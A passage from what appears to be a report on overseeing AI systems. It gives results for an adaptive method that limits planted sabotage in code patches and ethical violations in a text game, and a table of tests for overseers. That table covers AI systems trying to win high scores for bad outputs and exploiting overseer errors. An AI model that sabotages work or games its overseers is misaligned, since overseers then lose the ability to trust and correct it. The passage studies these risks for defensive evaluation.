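| Setting | Flawed patches used | Problems solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% | – |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

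The rate of harm follows the target closely, as the theory predicts. But at the 5% target, the system used 15 flawed patches and solved only seven more problems than it would have with minimal patches alone. Random choice would have achieved a gain of four or five, so the overseers' scores added very little. Most of the control came from knowing afterwards which patches had a flaw, which the researchers knew because they had planted the flaws.

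The overseers look more useful in a second experiment, which used a text adventure game that tempts the player to lie, steal and betray. With a target of 15%, the rate of avoidable ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. However, the model that played the game also counted the violations, in separate calls.

The method's main strength is that it adapts. In another test, the chance of sabotage jumped from 20% to 80% partway through and later fell back. With a target of 5%, the method's rate of harm during the high-sabotage period was 6.1%, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote whose threshold also adjusted to past results. An audit done before the jump would have missed it. But the method becomes more cautious only after someone notices harm. Overman and Bayati accept that this makes it a poor fit for very rare catastrophes, and that in many real settings reliable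 reports of harm are scarce or the reports come from another fallible judge.

### Matching tests to requirements

No single test covers all seven requirements for an overseer, so the table pairs each requirement with the most direct test. Some of these tests use planted faults, like the ones in the coding experiment. Developers already know what the faults are, so they can check the overseer without a specialist.

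| Requirement | Test | What the test leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Sandwiching, with specialists who judge the same outputs | Whether the overseer can judge tasks that are beyond every specialist |
| Information | Remove a known fact, such as an awkward trial, from some outputs and count how often the overseer notices | Omissions that the testers don't know about either |
| A sound standard | Several people rate the same outputs separately and explain their reasons | Whose view should count when they disagree |
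| Resistance to manipulation | People and AI systems try to win high scores for bad outputs | Tricks that only a more capable trainee would find |
| Errors that the trainee cannot exploit | Fresh audits during training, of random outputs and of those with the highest scores | Errors that the auditors share, and errors too rare for the sample |
| Speed and cost | Measure the time and money per verdict, including the audits | Whether the audits stay affordable as outputs become harder to check |
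| Openness to correction | Plant a fault in the overseer during a trial run and time how long people take to find and repair it | Whether people would notice a fault that nobody planted |
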